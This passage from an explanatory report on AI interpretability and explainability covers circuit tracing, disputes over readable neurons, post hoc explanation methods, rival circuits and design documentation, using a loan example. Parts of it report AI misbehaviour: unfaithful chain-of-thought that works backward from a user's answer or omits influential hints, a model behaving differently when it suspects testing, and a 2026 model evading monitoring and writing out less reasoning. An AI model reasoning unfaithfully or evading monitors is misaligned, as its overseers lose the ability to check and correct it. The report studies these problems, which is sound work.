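and the total input to t is the sum of all such contributions. With invented numbers, a feature for Texas might have an activation of 4 and a weight of 0.5 to a feature that favours the word "Austin", and so contribute 2.0. If other features contributed 1.8 and 0.4, the total would be 4.2, and Texas would account for just under half of it. This has the same form as the bank's credit score, with one important difference. The bank's 0.3 and −0.8 apply to every applicant, whereas the weights in one of these graphs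 apply to a single prompt.

### From Dallas to Austin

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave Haiku the words "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and it answered "Austin". Haiku might have memorised a similar sentence or worked out the state first.

The graph contained a two-step route from Dallas to Austin. Features for Dallas activated features for Texas, and the word "capital" activated features that favour naming a capital city. The Texas and capital-city features together activated features that favour the word "Austin". The graph also contained a shortcut from Dallas to Austin that bypassed Texas.

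These findings described the replacement model, so Lindsey and colleagues tested them on Haiku itself, having settled their labels and groupings beforehand. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened, the features for naming a capital hardly changed, and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the features for naming a capital, the model completed the sentence with something that was not a capital. They then ran the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas to find the features that stood for California. When they suppressed the Texas features and activated the California features on the Dallas prompt, the model answered "Sacramento".

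The swap is the most persuasive of these tests because we would not expect a model that had only memorised a sentence about Dallas to name California's capital when someone changed an intermediate step. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found a similar circuit in another model, Llama 3.1 8B, using its own neurons and no replacement model. Small groups of neurons mapped a city to its state, and manipulating them changed the answer.

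The shortcut is less certain. The forum post *Cross layer transcoders are incentivized to learn unfaithful* shows in a toy model that transcoders of this type can represent a multi-step computation as a sum of one-step computations with the same output. This error would create false shortcuts, but not a false intermediate step such as Texas.

### How much of the computation does tracing cover?

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published examples come from that quarter. They say that even in these examples, the findings cover only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

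Estimates of how much the replacement model leaves out depend on the measure used. When Ameisen and colleagues ran their largest replacement for a small 18-layer research model on its own, without error terms, it chose the same next token as the original in 50% of cases. The test used only tokens that the original had predicted correctly but with less than 80% confidence, so it excluded the easiest ones. In the graph for a single prompt, error terms make the replacement's output match the original's exactly, but they would do so however bad the features were. The match therefore isn't evidence that the two models compute the answer in the same way.

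More detail disappears when researchers simplify the graph. About a hundred features are active at each token, and even a short prompt can have millions of connections. The standard pruning removes about nine-tenths of the nodes and reduces the behaviour that the graph explains by a fifth. The pruned graph often still has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of connections, which the researchers condense by hand into a readable diagram.

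The method also does not explain why the model's attention goes where it does. In one test, the model was given the name "The National Digital Analytics Group" and the first letter of its acronym, N, and it added "DAG". The graph shows clear routes from the last three words to their initials, but almost no influence from "National". Ameisen and colleagues suspect that this word acted mainly by directing attention. In July 2025 the same team released a method for explaining attention patterns and adding them to the graphs, according to Anthropic's research page, *Transformer Circuits Thread*.

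A failure to find a mechanism is weak evidence that the mechanism is absent. When Haiku wrote a couplet ending in "rabbit", Lindsey and colleagues found features for that word active at the line break, before the model wrote the second line. Interventions there changed how likely the model was to end on that word, so it had apparently planned the rhyme. But they found planned words in only about half the poems they examined. In the others, Haiku may have improvised, or the features may not have captured the plan.

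*Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, Anthropic's summary of the two papers, reports that the analysis takes a few hours of human effort per prompt, even for prompts of only tens of words. Each graph explains one token of output. At two hours per token, explaining a 300-token letter refusing a loan would take 600 hours, or fifteen working weeks. About three-quarters of the graphs might not provide a satisfying explanation.

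Those figures date from March 2025 and concern a small model. Since then, according to Neuronpedia, a website for interpretability tools, several groups have rebuilt the method for open models. The models it lists, from Google, Meta and Alibaba, have about one to four billion parameters, a tiny fraction of the number in the largest models in use.

### The 2026 dispute over readable neurons

If neurons were readable after all, researchers could do without the replacement model and its errors. Several groups argued in 2026 that they are.

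Arora and colleagues, at the research organisation Transluce and Stanford University, studied how Llama 3.1 8B makes verbs agree with their subjects, as in "the parents are" and "the parent is". They ranked neurons by their estimated influence on the choice of verb, kept the top ones, and fixed all the others at their average activation. Let m be the model's score for the right verb minus its score for the wrong one. Their measure of success was

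faithfulness = (m with the chosen neurons − m with none) / (m with all neurons − m with none)

where "none" means that every neuron is fixed at its average. If m were 5 for the whole model, 1 with no neurons and 4.8 with the chosen ones, faithfulness would be 3.8/4 = 0.95. About 200 neurons were enough to bring it close to 1, roughly matching the best results with sparse-autoencoder features.

Earlier comparisons made neurons look worse partly because they measured the output of an MLP layer, where the neurons' contributions are already mixed together. Circuits found by measuring the activations directly were about a hundred times smaller. The test replaced only neurons with averages and left the attention layers running, so the 200 neurons do not handle grammar on their own.

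The idea reached a wider public in October 2026 through *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay by Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire. Cammarata had worked on some of the original evidence for superposition and now argues that the field misread it. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, Cammarata found that the cat-and-car neuron responds to a V shape that cats and cars share. Almost no neurons in the last layer of InceptionV1 had been easy to interpret, but 99–100% were after ordinary improvements to the model's architecture that left its size and training data unchanged.

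For Qwen3-32B, an open language model from Alibaba, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of "neuron poles" have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. Cammarata attributes many of the remaining oddities to a neuron's job growing in small steps. For example, one neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy", and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy".

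The 90% figure is much higher than the one from 2023, when a project Cammarata had started at OpenAI found about 1.7% of a model's neurons interpretable. Better tools and newer models explain some of the difference, and the way of counting may explain some too. A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation, positive or negative, so a neuron that does one job when positive and an unrelated job when negative counts as two clean poles. Cammarata calls the audits preliminary and says the exact number depends on how weak an activation can be and still count, and on what is considered a single thing.

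Goodfire's technical companion, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), gives firmer measurements for a different model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. This model uses only some of its blocks of neurons, called experts, for each token. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of activations in those experts raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. AI agents also wrote a description of each neuron tested, and a second model used the descriptions to judge, with 95% accuracy, whether a neuron would fire in a passage. However, this was a fairly easy test because the comparison was with random text, and the descriptions worked best for a neuron's strongest activations. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

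Anthropic published supporting evidence in November, from work in its fellowship programme. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what neurons add to the residual stream as well as what activates them. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B fires both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases it adds the name "John", although it looks polysemantic if judged only by its inputs. In the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

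The idea of superposition could still be right despite these results. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects something like it in the residual stream, where the need to compress information is greater, but not in the neurons. If so, a researcher could interpret each neuron fairly easily and still struggle to follow the information that passes between them.

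Critics have challenged both the evidence and its importance. In a pseudonymous forum post, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) repeated the switching-off test on 23 open models, allowing the same 2.9% rise in loss. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed for each token fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the largest has far more neurons, so the number needed was about twenty times as high. For anyone trying to follow a computation, the number matters more than the share. In the remarks that *Media Monitor* relays, Chris Potts of Stanford called Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch that makes the underlying problems no easier.

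Sparse autoencoders, the rival approach, have difficulties too. They treat a concept as a direction in the model's internal space, and its strength as the distance along that direction. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) trained a single direction that made a language model perform four different tasks, depending only on how strongly it was applied. Two other directions each produced one task, but their sum produced a third, unrelated one. These results show that a label for a direction can be right at one strength and wrong at another. Hewitt trained the directions specifically to have these effects, so the effects may be rare in ordinary use.

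Research from 2026 makes it likely that most neurons in the open models studied have functions a person can name. This differs substantially from what most researchers believed in 2023.

### Why labels are not explanations

According to *Media Monitor*, Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit research group, wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of top models. Hilton's figure can be true even if Cammarata's 90% is right, because Cammarata counts the parts that have a sensible label, while Hilton estimates how much of the computation anyone can account for. There is no agreed way to measure how much of the computation is understood, so Hilton's figure is best read as a rough way of saying that it is very little.

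A test of Qwen3.6 kept only the 320 strongest of the 4,096 neurons in the active experts, in every layer and for every token. At that rate, a model with a few dozen layers would use roughly ten thousand neurons to produce one token. Even if every neuron were labeled correctly, a reader would know which concepts were present but not how the model weighed them against one another.

A feature's label also doesn't show whether the model used the concept. Suppose the bank has a language model read a loan application, and researchers find active features for missed payments, the applicant's age and a foreign surname. The application mentions all three, so any model that reads it competently will represent them. To find out whether the surname affected the recommendation, the researchers have to suppress that feature and see whether the recommendation changes.

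Suppressing a feature can also mislead researchers. Shone and Dunlap found that many neurons usually have to be changed to make a model get a fact wrong, though most of the neurons involved represent something related to that fact. When a model can reach the same answer in several ways, blocking one may not change the answer, even if the model was using it. The researchers who suppressed the surname feature and saw no change therefore could not conclude that the model had not used the surname, because it might also have inferred the applicant's origin from the address.

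### What developers say they understand, and what they do with it

Developers have been frank about how little they understand large models in general. In late 2025, Anthropic's *Transformer Circuits Thread* said of modern language models that "nobody really knows how they work internally". *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* was slightly more specific, saying that "we don't understand how models do most of the things they do".

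Because of this difficulty, Google DeepMind's team moved away from ambitious reverse-engineering and towards solving specific safety problems, with measurable tests of progress, as *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) announced. Neel Nanda had led the work that fully explained the modular-addition network. OpenAI's interest in interpretability seems to have grown. In 2026, The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reported that OpenAI had discussed acquiring or partnering with Goodfire, and that Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was particularly interested in Cammarata's work.

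Anthropic's more recent research has also aimed for less than a full account. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) describes a technique for identifying the concepts that a model is ready to put into words at a given moment, including some that never appear in its output. This would help an auditor who suspects a model of concealing something. But the paper describes these concepts as a small, privileged set on top of a much larger volume of automatic processing, which the technique does not cover.

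Partial knowledge can still be useful. OpenAI's researchers studying emergent misalignment used a sparse autoencoder to find a feature associated with toxic characters in the training text. Strengthening it made a normal model misbehave, and weakening it made a misaligned model behave better. Shone and Dunlap's companion study, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, tested methods meant to make a model forget hazardous knowledge about cyberattacks and found that most appear to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. A developer who saw only the low test scores might have told regulators that the knowledge was gone. In the same study, neurons helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in fine-tuned models, but were usually worse than trained classifiers at detecting harmful text.

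Findings about a model's internals have also informed at least one release decision. Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, Anthropic noticed that the model often said it was probably being tested, which cast doubt on its good behaviour in those tests. Researchers suppressed internal representations connected with that suspicion, and the model then misbehaved more often in some tests. Anthropic described this in the model's system card, weighed it alongside behavioural test results, and released the model. The finding helped the company decide how far to trust its tests, and the company did not need to explain any particular answer to make that judgement.

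### What a developer could tell the loan applicant

Suppose the bank's language model recommends refusing a loan, and its developer has full access to the parameters and is willing to spend a few weeks on the case.

The developer could say with good evidence that the model represented the missed payments. This requires finding a neuron or feature that responds to missed payments across many applications and rarely to anything else, which researchers can often do.

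The developer could probably also say that the missed payments contributed to the refusal, if suppressing the feature in this application made approval more likely. This is a stronger claim, and the developer would have to check that the intervention had not just disrupted the model in general. A reasonable way to check would be to compare the result with the effect of suppressing unrelated features of similar strength.

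With some luck, the developer could describe a route through the model, as Lindsey and colleagues did for Dallas and Austin. For example, the missed payments might have activated features for unreliability, which made the word "refuse" more likely. The chances of success are lower than in their study, because a loan application is much longer than a sentence about Texas and the judgement is less clear-cut. The developer should present any such route as one of an unknown number that contributed to the answer.

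Tracing could not rule out that the applicant's surname had played a part, because it might have missed the relevant features, and the model might have had another route to the same result. Behavioural testing with applications that differ only in the surname would give better evidence on this point.

The developer also could not fully explain why the model recommended refusal. It could partly answer the applicant's question about which information in the file had counted, but it could say very little about how the model had combined that information.

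## How can we tell whether an account of a model's inner workings is true?

An account of a model's inner workings can be convincing and still be false. Suppose a model recommends refusing a loan, and the explanation given is that the applicant missed two payments. Most people would expect a lender to give that reason, so it would sound right even if the model had ignored the payments and relied on the applicant's address. How plausible an explanation seems depends on what its audience already believes, so plausibility doesn't show that the explanation is faithful to what happened in the model.

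An internal explanation is credible only if it makes a claim that could be false and someone independent of the developer can run a test that would expose the falsehood. "The model weighed all the relevant factors" fails because no result would count against it. "Without the missed payments, the model would have recommended approval" could be false, and anyone able to submit applications can check it. "The missed payments activated a feature for unreliability" could also be false, but only someone who can read the model's activations can check it. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) defines explanations in that field as causal and falsifiable, which covers part of this standard.

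### Why post hoc methods disagree

Post hoc methods are usually the easiest way to get an explanation of a complicated model. *Local approximation* runs the model on many slightly altered versions of one application and fits a simple formula to the results. *Feature attribution* scores each input's contribution to the output, often by comparison with a reference case. A *counterfactual* is a change to the inputs, preferably a small one, that would have reversed the decision.

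These methods can give different main factors even for the bank's two-variable formula, s = 1.0 + 0.3 × (years of credit history) − 0.8 × (missed payments). The refused applicant had one year of history and two missed payments, which gives a score of −0.3. A local approximation measures how the score responds to small changes. One more missed payment lowers the score by 0.8 and one more year of history raises it by 0.3, so by this method missed payments are the main factor.

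Now suppose the average applicant has six years of history and one missed payment, which gives a score of 2.0. A common kind of attribution divides up the gap of 2.3 between that score and the refused applicant's. The five fewer years of history account for 5 × 0.3 = 1.5, and the extra missed payment accounts for 0.8. The main factor is now the short credit history.

Both answers are correct, because sensitivity to a small change differs from distance from the average. Counterfactuals do not identify a single main reason either. The bank approves a loan when s is above about 0.85, so the applicant would have succeeded with no missed payments (s = 1.3) or with four more years of history (s = 0.9). If a refusal letter gave only "the main reason", that reason would depend on which method the bank's software used.

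The simple account can also be wrong for more complicated models. *Explaining Explanations in AI* (Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter, 2019) borrows an example about identifying an animal. Someone told that an animal has six legs and four wings may conclude that it is a bee. Learning that it has three wings would not change this conclusion, since a bee can lose a wing, but learning that it has two might suggest a fly. The same person would call it a spider only if it had eight legs and no wings. Fixed weights for legs and wings cannot describe this reasoning, because the effect of changing one number depends on the size of the change and on the other number.

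Krishna, Han and colleagues compared popular explanation methods in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022) and found that they often gave conflicting explanations of the same prediction. The practitioners they interviewed mostly used rules of thumb to choose between them.

A dishonest developer can also exploit these methods. The altered applications used in local approximation often look unrealistic, such as one from a 20-year-old with 30 years of credit history. A lender could build a system that recognises such applications and treats them fairly, while judging real applicants by race. *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2020) demonstrated this against the two widely used methods in its title. The classifiers discriminated on real cases, but the explanations often attributed their decisions to harmless features.

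According to *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a critique of the field's statistical methods, maps of the parts of a picture that supposedly influenced a model can still look plausible after someone has randomised the model's parameters and so destroyed what it had learned.

### Are these explanations insincere?

Babic and Cohen call post hoc explanation methods "insincere-by-design" because nothing guarantees that they will find the reasons that produced the decision. An applicant who follows the advice in such an explanation may be refused again, and a reviewer may assess reasons that played no part in the decision. Babic and Cohen also think these explanations cannot support blame or praise, since both depend on why a decision was made.

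They prefer models simple enough to read, like the bank's formula. Using such a model removes the problem of faithfulness, but the example above shows that "the main reason" can still be ambiguous even when everyone can see the whole computation.

The best defence of post hoc methods is that useful models are often false. Mittelstadt and colleagues compare them to Newtonian physics, which fails at very large and very small scales but which engineers use safely every day because they know where it fails. Similarly, an approximation of a credit model could help a loan officer answer "what if" questions if somebody has tested where it is accurate and the officer knows the limits. Mittelstadt and colleagues found in 2019 that researchers generally avoided this testing.

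This defence works for trained staff who use the same system repeatedly, but it is much weaker for an applicant who receives one explanation and cannot learn its limits.

Counterfactual explanations are easier to defend. "With no missed payments, you would have got the loan" is true if the bank ran its actual model on the changed application and the model approved it. The statement cannot misdescribe the model's mechanism because it makes no claim about how the model works inside.

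### Changing the mechanism and checking the result

A claim about the mechanism itself needs a stronger test. Researchers alter the supposed mechanism and check whether the output matches their prediction, as they did when they replaced Texas with California in the Dallas example.

Researchers at Anthropic tested an even more specific prediction in an experiment on arithmetic. They had found a feature in Claude 3.5 Haiku that is active when the model adds a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9. Unexpectedly, it was also active when the model predicted the year in an academic citation. The year before the journal's founding was 1959 and the volume number was 36, so the right year was their sum, 1995. If the feature supplied the last digit, replacing it with the feature for 9 plus 9 should produce a year ending in 8. When the researchers made this replacement, the model's prediction changed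 to 1998.

To test a whole algorithm, researchers repeat such swaps many times. They propose a series of steps that the network might follow and a place where it might store each intermediate result. They run the network on two inputs, copy the activations at one of those places from one run into the other, and work out what the proposed algorithm would output after the same swap. The score is

interchange-intervention accuracy = (swaps where the network's output matches the algorithm's) / (all swaps)

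A score of 1 means that the network behaved as predicted every time.

Such tests rest on assumptions that researchers often leave unstated. *Position* (2026) argues that researchers should disclose these assumptions, and lists several for the common technique of copying activations between runs. One is that the chosen components include every causal pathway, although models often have several routes to the same answer. Another is that the intervention does not activate a pathway that would otherwise stay dormant. If it does, the output may change as predicted, but for the wrong reason.

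Researchers also need to know how often their method would find a mechanism where none exists. In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and found apparently significant brain activity using a standard analysis. They had run many comparisons without correcting for chance. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* reports that most of the main interpretability methods can produce plausible explanations of networks with random parameters, which have learned nothing. It recommends running the same analysis on a randomised copy of the network and trusting only effects that exceed those found in the copy. For probes, which are small classifiers trained to read a fact from a model's activations, this comparison eliminated some false discoveries and made many of the remaining effects much smaller.

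### Can incompatible explanations pass the same test?

A harder problem is that several incompatible explanations may all pass the same tests. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks so small that they could list and test all the possible explanations. One network computed XOR, which outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. A network could do this in many ways. For example, it could check that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1, or check separately for "only the first" and "only the second".

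The network had just two hidden layers of three neurons. Méloux and colleagues found 85 circuits within it that computed XOR perfectly on their own. On average, each circuit's neurons could be consistently interpreted as logical steps in about 536 ways. The researchers also started from two candidate algorithms and looked for places where the network might implement them. Both algorithms passed the swapping test perfectly, in a total of 159 arrangements.

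Larger networks had more explanations. When the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. Training one network on several logical functions at once reduced the number. This is some reason to hope that models trained on many tasks have fewer rival explanations, but nobody can list all the circuits in a large language model to check.

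*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves a more general result. The swapping test needs a rule for translating the network's activations into the algorithm's intermediate values. If that rule can be as complicated as one likes, then under fairly mild assumptions any network can be matched perfectly to any algorithm for the task. A perfect match may therefore come from the translation rule rather than from the network's own computation.

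They confirmed this on language models with random parameters. The task was to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", where the answer is "Mary". The random models could not do this, yet they scored 100% on the swapping test when the translation was flexible enough. Most researchers avoid the problem by allowing only simple, linear translations. But that assumes models store information linearly, and if they don't, Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to decide how complex a translation to allow.

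*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) replies that passing the test shows only that a network implements an algorithm in a minimal sense. A good explanation must also predict what the network will do with inputs that nobody used to find the explanation, which contrived translations are unlikely to do. If a model has a general procedure for checking whether a price lies between two limits, the explanation should still hold when the prices are in Turkish lira instead of dollars. This requirement is sensible and researchers can apply it now. It rules out some rival explanations but may leave more than one.

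Two studies from 2026 reach different conclusions about how serious the problem is in real language models. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues extracted 75 circuits for copying sequences of tokens from five open models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. They varied how common the tokens were and repeated each extraction three times. The circuits looked different, but a circuit found with rare tokens also worked on common ones. In all but the smallest model, a core that most of the circuits shared recovered at least 99% of their performance. On this evidence, the extraction method picks one of many interchangeable descriptions of a single mechanism. They also checked that their tests could detect a real difference, using small models that they had trained to follow two different rules.

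*Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) varied the analyst's choices instead of the inputs. It analysed GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019, on the task with Mary and John, using thousands of combinations of settings, all from published software. A fixed program turned each circuit into a short statement of the kind a company might file with a regulator, describing where in the model the behaviour arises and how many components it involves. About half the combinations produced no usable circuit. Among the other 7,561, two randomly chosen analyses gave different statements 73.2% of the time. The most common statement (41.1%) located the behaviour in the early layers, and the next most common (28.5%) located it in the late layers.

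Some of this disagreement was about the circuit's size. When Mahale removed size from the statement and compared only circuits of equal size, 27.1% of pairs still disagreed about the location. The circuits' agreement on a measure of function was barely above chance, so they were not interchangeable in what they did either. They did carry some information, since random sets of connections of the same size disagreed considerably more often.

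The two results are compatible. Bayat Makou and colleagues used one extraction method throughout, and Mahale changed the method. It seems likely that a circuit can be a stable finding relative to one procedure and still change when another competent analyst makes different choices. Mahale proposes that a statement should be acceptable as evidence only if

π* ≥ 1 − α

where π* is the share of reasonable analyses that give the commonest statement and α is the disagreement that the regulator will tolerate. Even at a tolerance of 20%, the loosest that Mahale considered, the commonest statement would need 80% and had 41.1%. Mahale tested one small model on one task, so the figures may not apply to others, but any developer who publishes a circuit could report π* for it.

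Whether an explanation needs to be unique depends on how it will be used. Méloux and colleagues point out that an explanation may be good enough if it helps people predict or control the model, even if others would do as well. A developer trying to stop a model from producing insecure code may need only one intervention that works. But if an applicant asks whether the model used a foreign surname, and one circuit that passes the tests includes the surname while another does not, the applicant still can't tell whether the model used it.

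### What is a model's account of itself worth?

Asking a language model to explain its own output takes little effort and produces fluent explanations. Researchers at Anthropic compared one such explanation with a trace of the computation. They asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for 36 + 59, and it answered 95. The trace showed two calculations in parallel. One estimated that the sum was near 92, and the other worked out that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 must end in 5. Together these gave 95.

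When asked how it had got the answer, the model replied that it had added 6 and 9, carried the 1, and then added the tens. Schools teach addition this way, but the trace showed no sign of it. *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations people had written, and learned to do arithmetic separately, during training. If so, such an explanation is evidence of how people usually explain the answer, and the model could give the same one however it had reached that answer.

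Many recent models write out their reasoning, called a *chain of thought*, before they answer. The model reads this text as it continues, so the text can affect the answer and is more likely to be faithful than an explanation written afterwards. But it can still mislead. In one case, Haiku had to work out the cosine of 23,423 and multiply it by 5, and the user claimed to have got 4. The trace showed that the model worked backwards from the user's figure, dividing 4 by 5 and giving the result, 0.8, as the cosine. When the researchers changed the user's figure, the written reasoning changed to reach the new one. In an easier problem that required the square root of 64, the model reached 8 whatever the user suggested.

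The standard way to measure this on a larger scale is to put a hint in a multiple-choice question, such as a remark that the user favours answer C. If the model changes its answer to match, the hint presumably influenced it, and researchers check whether the written reasoning acknowledges the hint. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that when Chen and colleagues did this in 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25% of such cases and DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open model, in 39%.

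Young repeated the test on 12 open models and found acknowledgement rates from 39.7% to 89.9%. The rate depended more on a model's family and training than on its size. It also varied with the hint, from 35.5% for an appeal to consistency to 53.9% for a user's opinion. These figures are somewhat uncertain because it is difficult to decide what counts as an acknowledgement. Three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates that differed by up to 12.9 percentage points.

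Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 50% chance that a surname influenced a loan recommendation, and then finds no mention of it in the written reasoning. If the model acknowledges such influences 39.7% of the time, and never claims one that did not exist, the probability falls only to

0.5 × 0.603 / (0.5 × 0.603 + 0.5) ≈ 0.38

For a model that acknowledges them 89.9% of the time, it falls to about 0.09. The auditor would rarely know which figure applied, since nobody has measured the rate for surnames in loan applications. A factor's absence from the written reasoning is therefore weak evidence that it played no part.

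The user may not see the most informative text. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 cases in which a hint had influenced one of 12 open models. In 55.4% of them, the model acknowledged the hint in its preliminary reasoning but not in its final answer. In another 11.8%, it acknowledged the hint in neither. A user who saw only the final answer would miss most of the acknowledgements.

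A model's activations may contain more information than its written reasoning does. *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026) summarises 2026 results from Mirtaheri and Belkin, who trained probes to predict from a model's activations whether it would use a hint. Probes applied before the model had written any reasoning did as well as a second language model that had read all of it. Probes applied after the reasoning did better still.

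Written reasoning is still worth reading. If a model writes that an applicant's surname suggests a higher risk, the bank has good reason to investigate, even if it can't be sure that this reasoning caused the model's assessment. But models may write less of it in future. Mills (2026), in *AI models are becoming unknowable*, reported that GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, was better at avoiding monitoring and wrote out its reasoning less often than earlier models. OpenAI said it had not intended the reduction. Jakub Pachocki, its chief scientist, expected models' thoughts to become even harder to monitor.

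### Who can run the tests?

Most of these tests require the model's parameters, and the developers of many leading models keep those secret. Anyone with access to Haiku could have asked it to add 36 and 59, but only Anthropic could look for the feature that supplied the 5, or replace it and see what happened. Outsiders can test whether the method works in general by trying it on an open model, as several groups have done, but this doesn't tell them whether a particular claim about Haiku is true. The researchers who found rival explanations also worked on networks they had trained themselves or on small open models.

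Outsiders who don't have the model's parameters can still test claims about its behaviour. They can change the user's suggested answer and see whether the reasoning follows it, or check a counterfactual by submitting the changed application. They can also run hint experiments if the developer lets users see the model's reasoning.

An explanation that arrives over the internet is difficult to check in any other way. Le Merrer and Trédan, whom Babic and Cohen cite, call this the bouncer problem. A nightclub bouncer can turn someone away for one reason and give another, and that person knows only the stated reason. A remote service can do the same to its users.

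Outsiders could refute a bank's claim that its model doesn't use surnames by submitting applications that differ only in the surname. But if the bank says that missed payments led to refusal through an internal feature for unreliability, outsiders could at most confirm that missed payments lead to refusal. An independent auditor would need the model's parameters to check whether that feature was involved, and Mahale's results suggest that the auditor should choose the method of analysis before seeing the bank's explanation.

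## What belongs in an explanation of a system's design and deployment?

Explaining a system's design requires that somebody kept evidence of what its makers decided and why, but it doesn't require reading the model's parameters.

Selbst and Barocas think judging a model requires knowing at least the values and constraints behind the project, how these shaped the model, and how its outputs are used in final decisions. Loi and colleagues ask for the system's goal (value transparency), how the developers turned that goal into something measurable (translation transparency), and how well the system achieves the goal (performance transparency). They also ask for proof that the same rules apply to everyone (consistency transparency). Kroll asks who set the requirements, which alternatives they considered and why they rejected them, and whether a harmful result would follow from every design or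 only from some.

These demands overlap. Merged, and put roughly in the order in which a project makes its decisions, they come to eight items:

1. The purpose of the system, who set it and who benefits. The evidence would be project proposals, contracts and the minutes of the meeting that approved the work.
2. The constraints, such as money, staff, law and competition. Budgets, legal advice and letters to data suppliers would show these.
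3. The translation of the purpose into something a model can predict, including which inputs it may use and which people it covers. This should be in the technical specification and the definition of the training labels.
4. The data and the training method. The evidence is dataset records, code and training logs.
5. The rejected alternatives and the reasons for rejecting them. Comparative test results and reviewers' comments would support this.
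6. The performance of the system and how the developers weighed one kind of error against another. This needs the test plan, a description of the test data and the full results.
7. The use of the outputs, including cut-offs and human review. Operating manuals would show the policy, and logs of how often staff overrode the model would show the practice.
8. The changes since release, and who approved them. The evidence is dated version histories and monitoring reports.

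Most items need evidence of both a fact and the reason for it. A log can prove that the bank's cut-off was 0.7 on a given day, but establishing why it was set there requires a memo or a witness.

### Two applicants and two targets

Suppose a lender has enough money for one more loan and two people apply. Applicant A has an 8% chance of default, and would earn the lender $400 by repaying and cost it $5,000 by defaulting. Applicant B has a 12% chance of default, and would earn it $900 or cost it $5,000. If p is the chance of default, g the gain from repayment and c the cost of default, then

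expected profit = (1 − p) × g − p × c

For A this is 0.92 × $400 − 0.08 × $5,000 = −$32. For B it is 0.88 × $900 − 0.12 × $5,000 = $192.

A model built to minimise default ranks A above B, while a model built to maximise profit does the reverse. Reading either model would reveal its rule, but not why the lender chose that target. Perhaps a regulator had complained about bad loans, or shareholders about profits. It would also be incomplete to explain only that the lender wanted to minimise default, because the surest way to do that is to lend to nobody. The lender must have had a second aim, such as making a certain number of loans each month.

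The price of the loan needs explaining too. If B brought in only $400, like A, the expected profit would be −$248. The lender would break even on B with a gain of about $682, so it is asking for $218 more than the risk requires, ignoring its other costs. That might be an ordinary margin, but Selbst and Barocas point out that a predatory lender could use the same prediction of default to find people who will accept an unfairly high rate. Documents that cover only the model would not show which of these is happening.

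The same prediction can also lead to different treatment. In another of their examples, one creditor automatically rejects anyone with more than a 50% chance of default, while a credit union sends everyone between 40% and 60% to a loan officer. The creditor would therefore reject an applicant at 55% without the review that the credit union would provide. They also describe a real case in Chicago, where the police used a model to predict the 400 people most likely to be involved in violent crime in a year. The city had sought funding by saying it would offer these people more social services, but it only put them under surveillance.

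### How a purpose becomes a prediction

Nobody can measure creditworthiness directly. *Toward Operationalizing Pipeline-aware ML Fairness*, a 2023 research agenda, gives the example of a bank that predicts the probability of a missed payment instead. With that target, someone who pays a week late may count the same as someone who never pays again.

Such definitions involve choices that people might dispute, even when they look like technicalities. Loi and colleagues imagine an airline that wants to predict which customers it is losing. It could count everyone who brought in no revenue for a year, or only those who also took no flights. The second definition would leave out people who flew free on promotions. In their example of face recognition at a stadium, the developers treat letting in a terrorist as no worse than turning away an innocent fan. Security experts would probably object to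 that choice, but they can do so only if someone tells them about it.

Passi and Barocas (2019) give the fullest account of how a real team settled on a target, in *Problem Formulation and Fairness*. One of them spent six months working as a data scientist at an American company. They follow its subsidiary CarCorp (a pseudonym), which sold car dealers the details of people with poor credit who wanted a car loan. CarCorp wanted to improve the "quality" of these leads so that the dealers would keep buying them.

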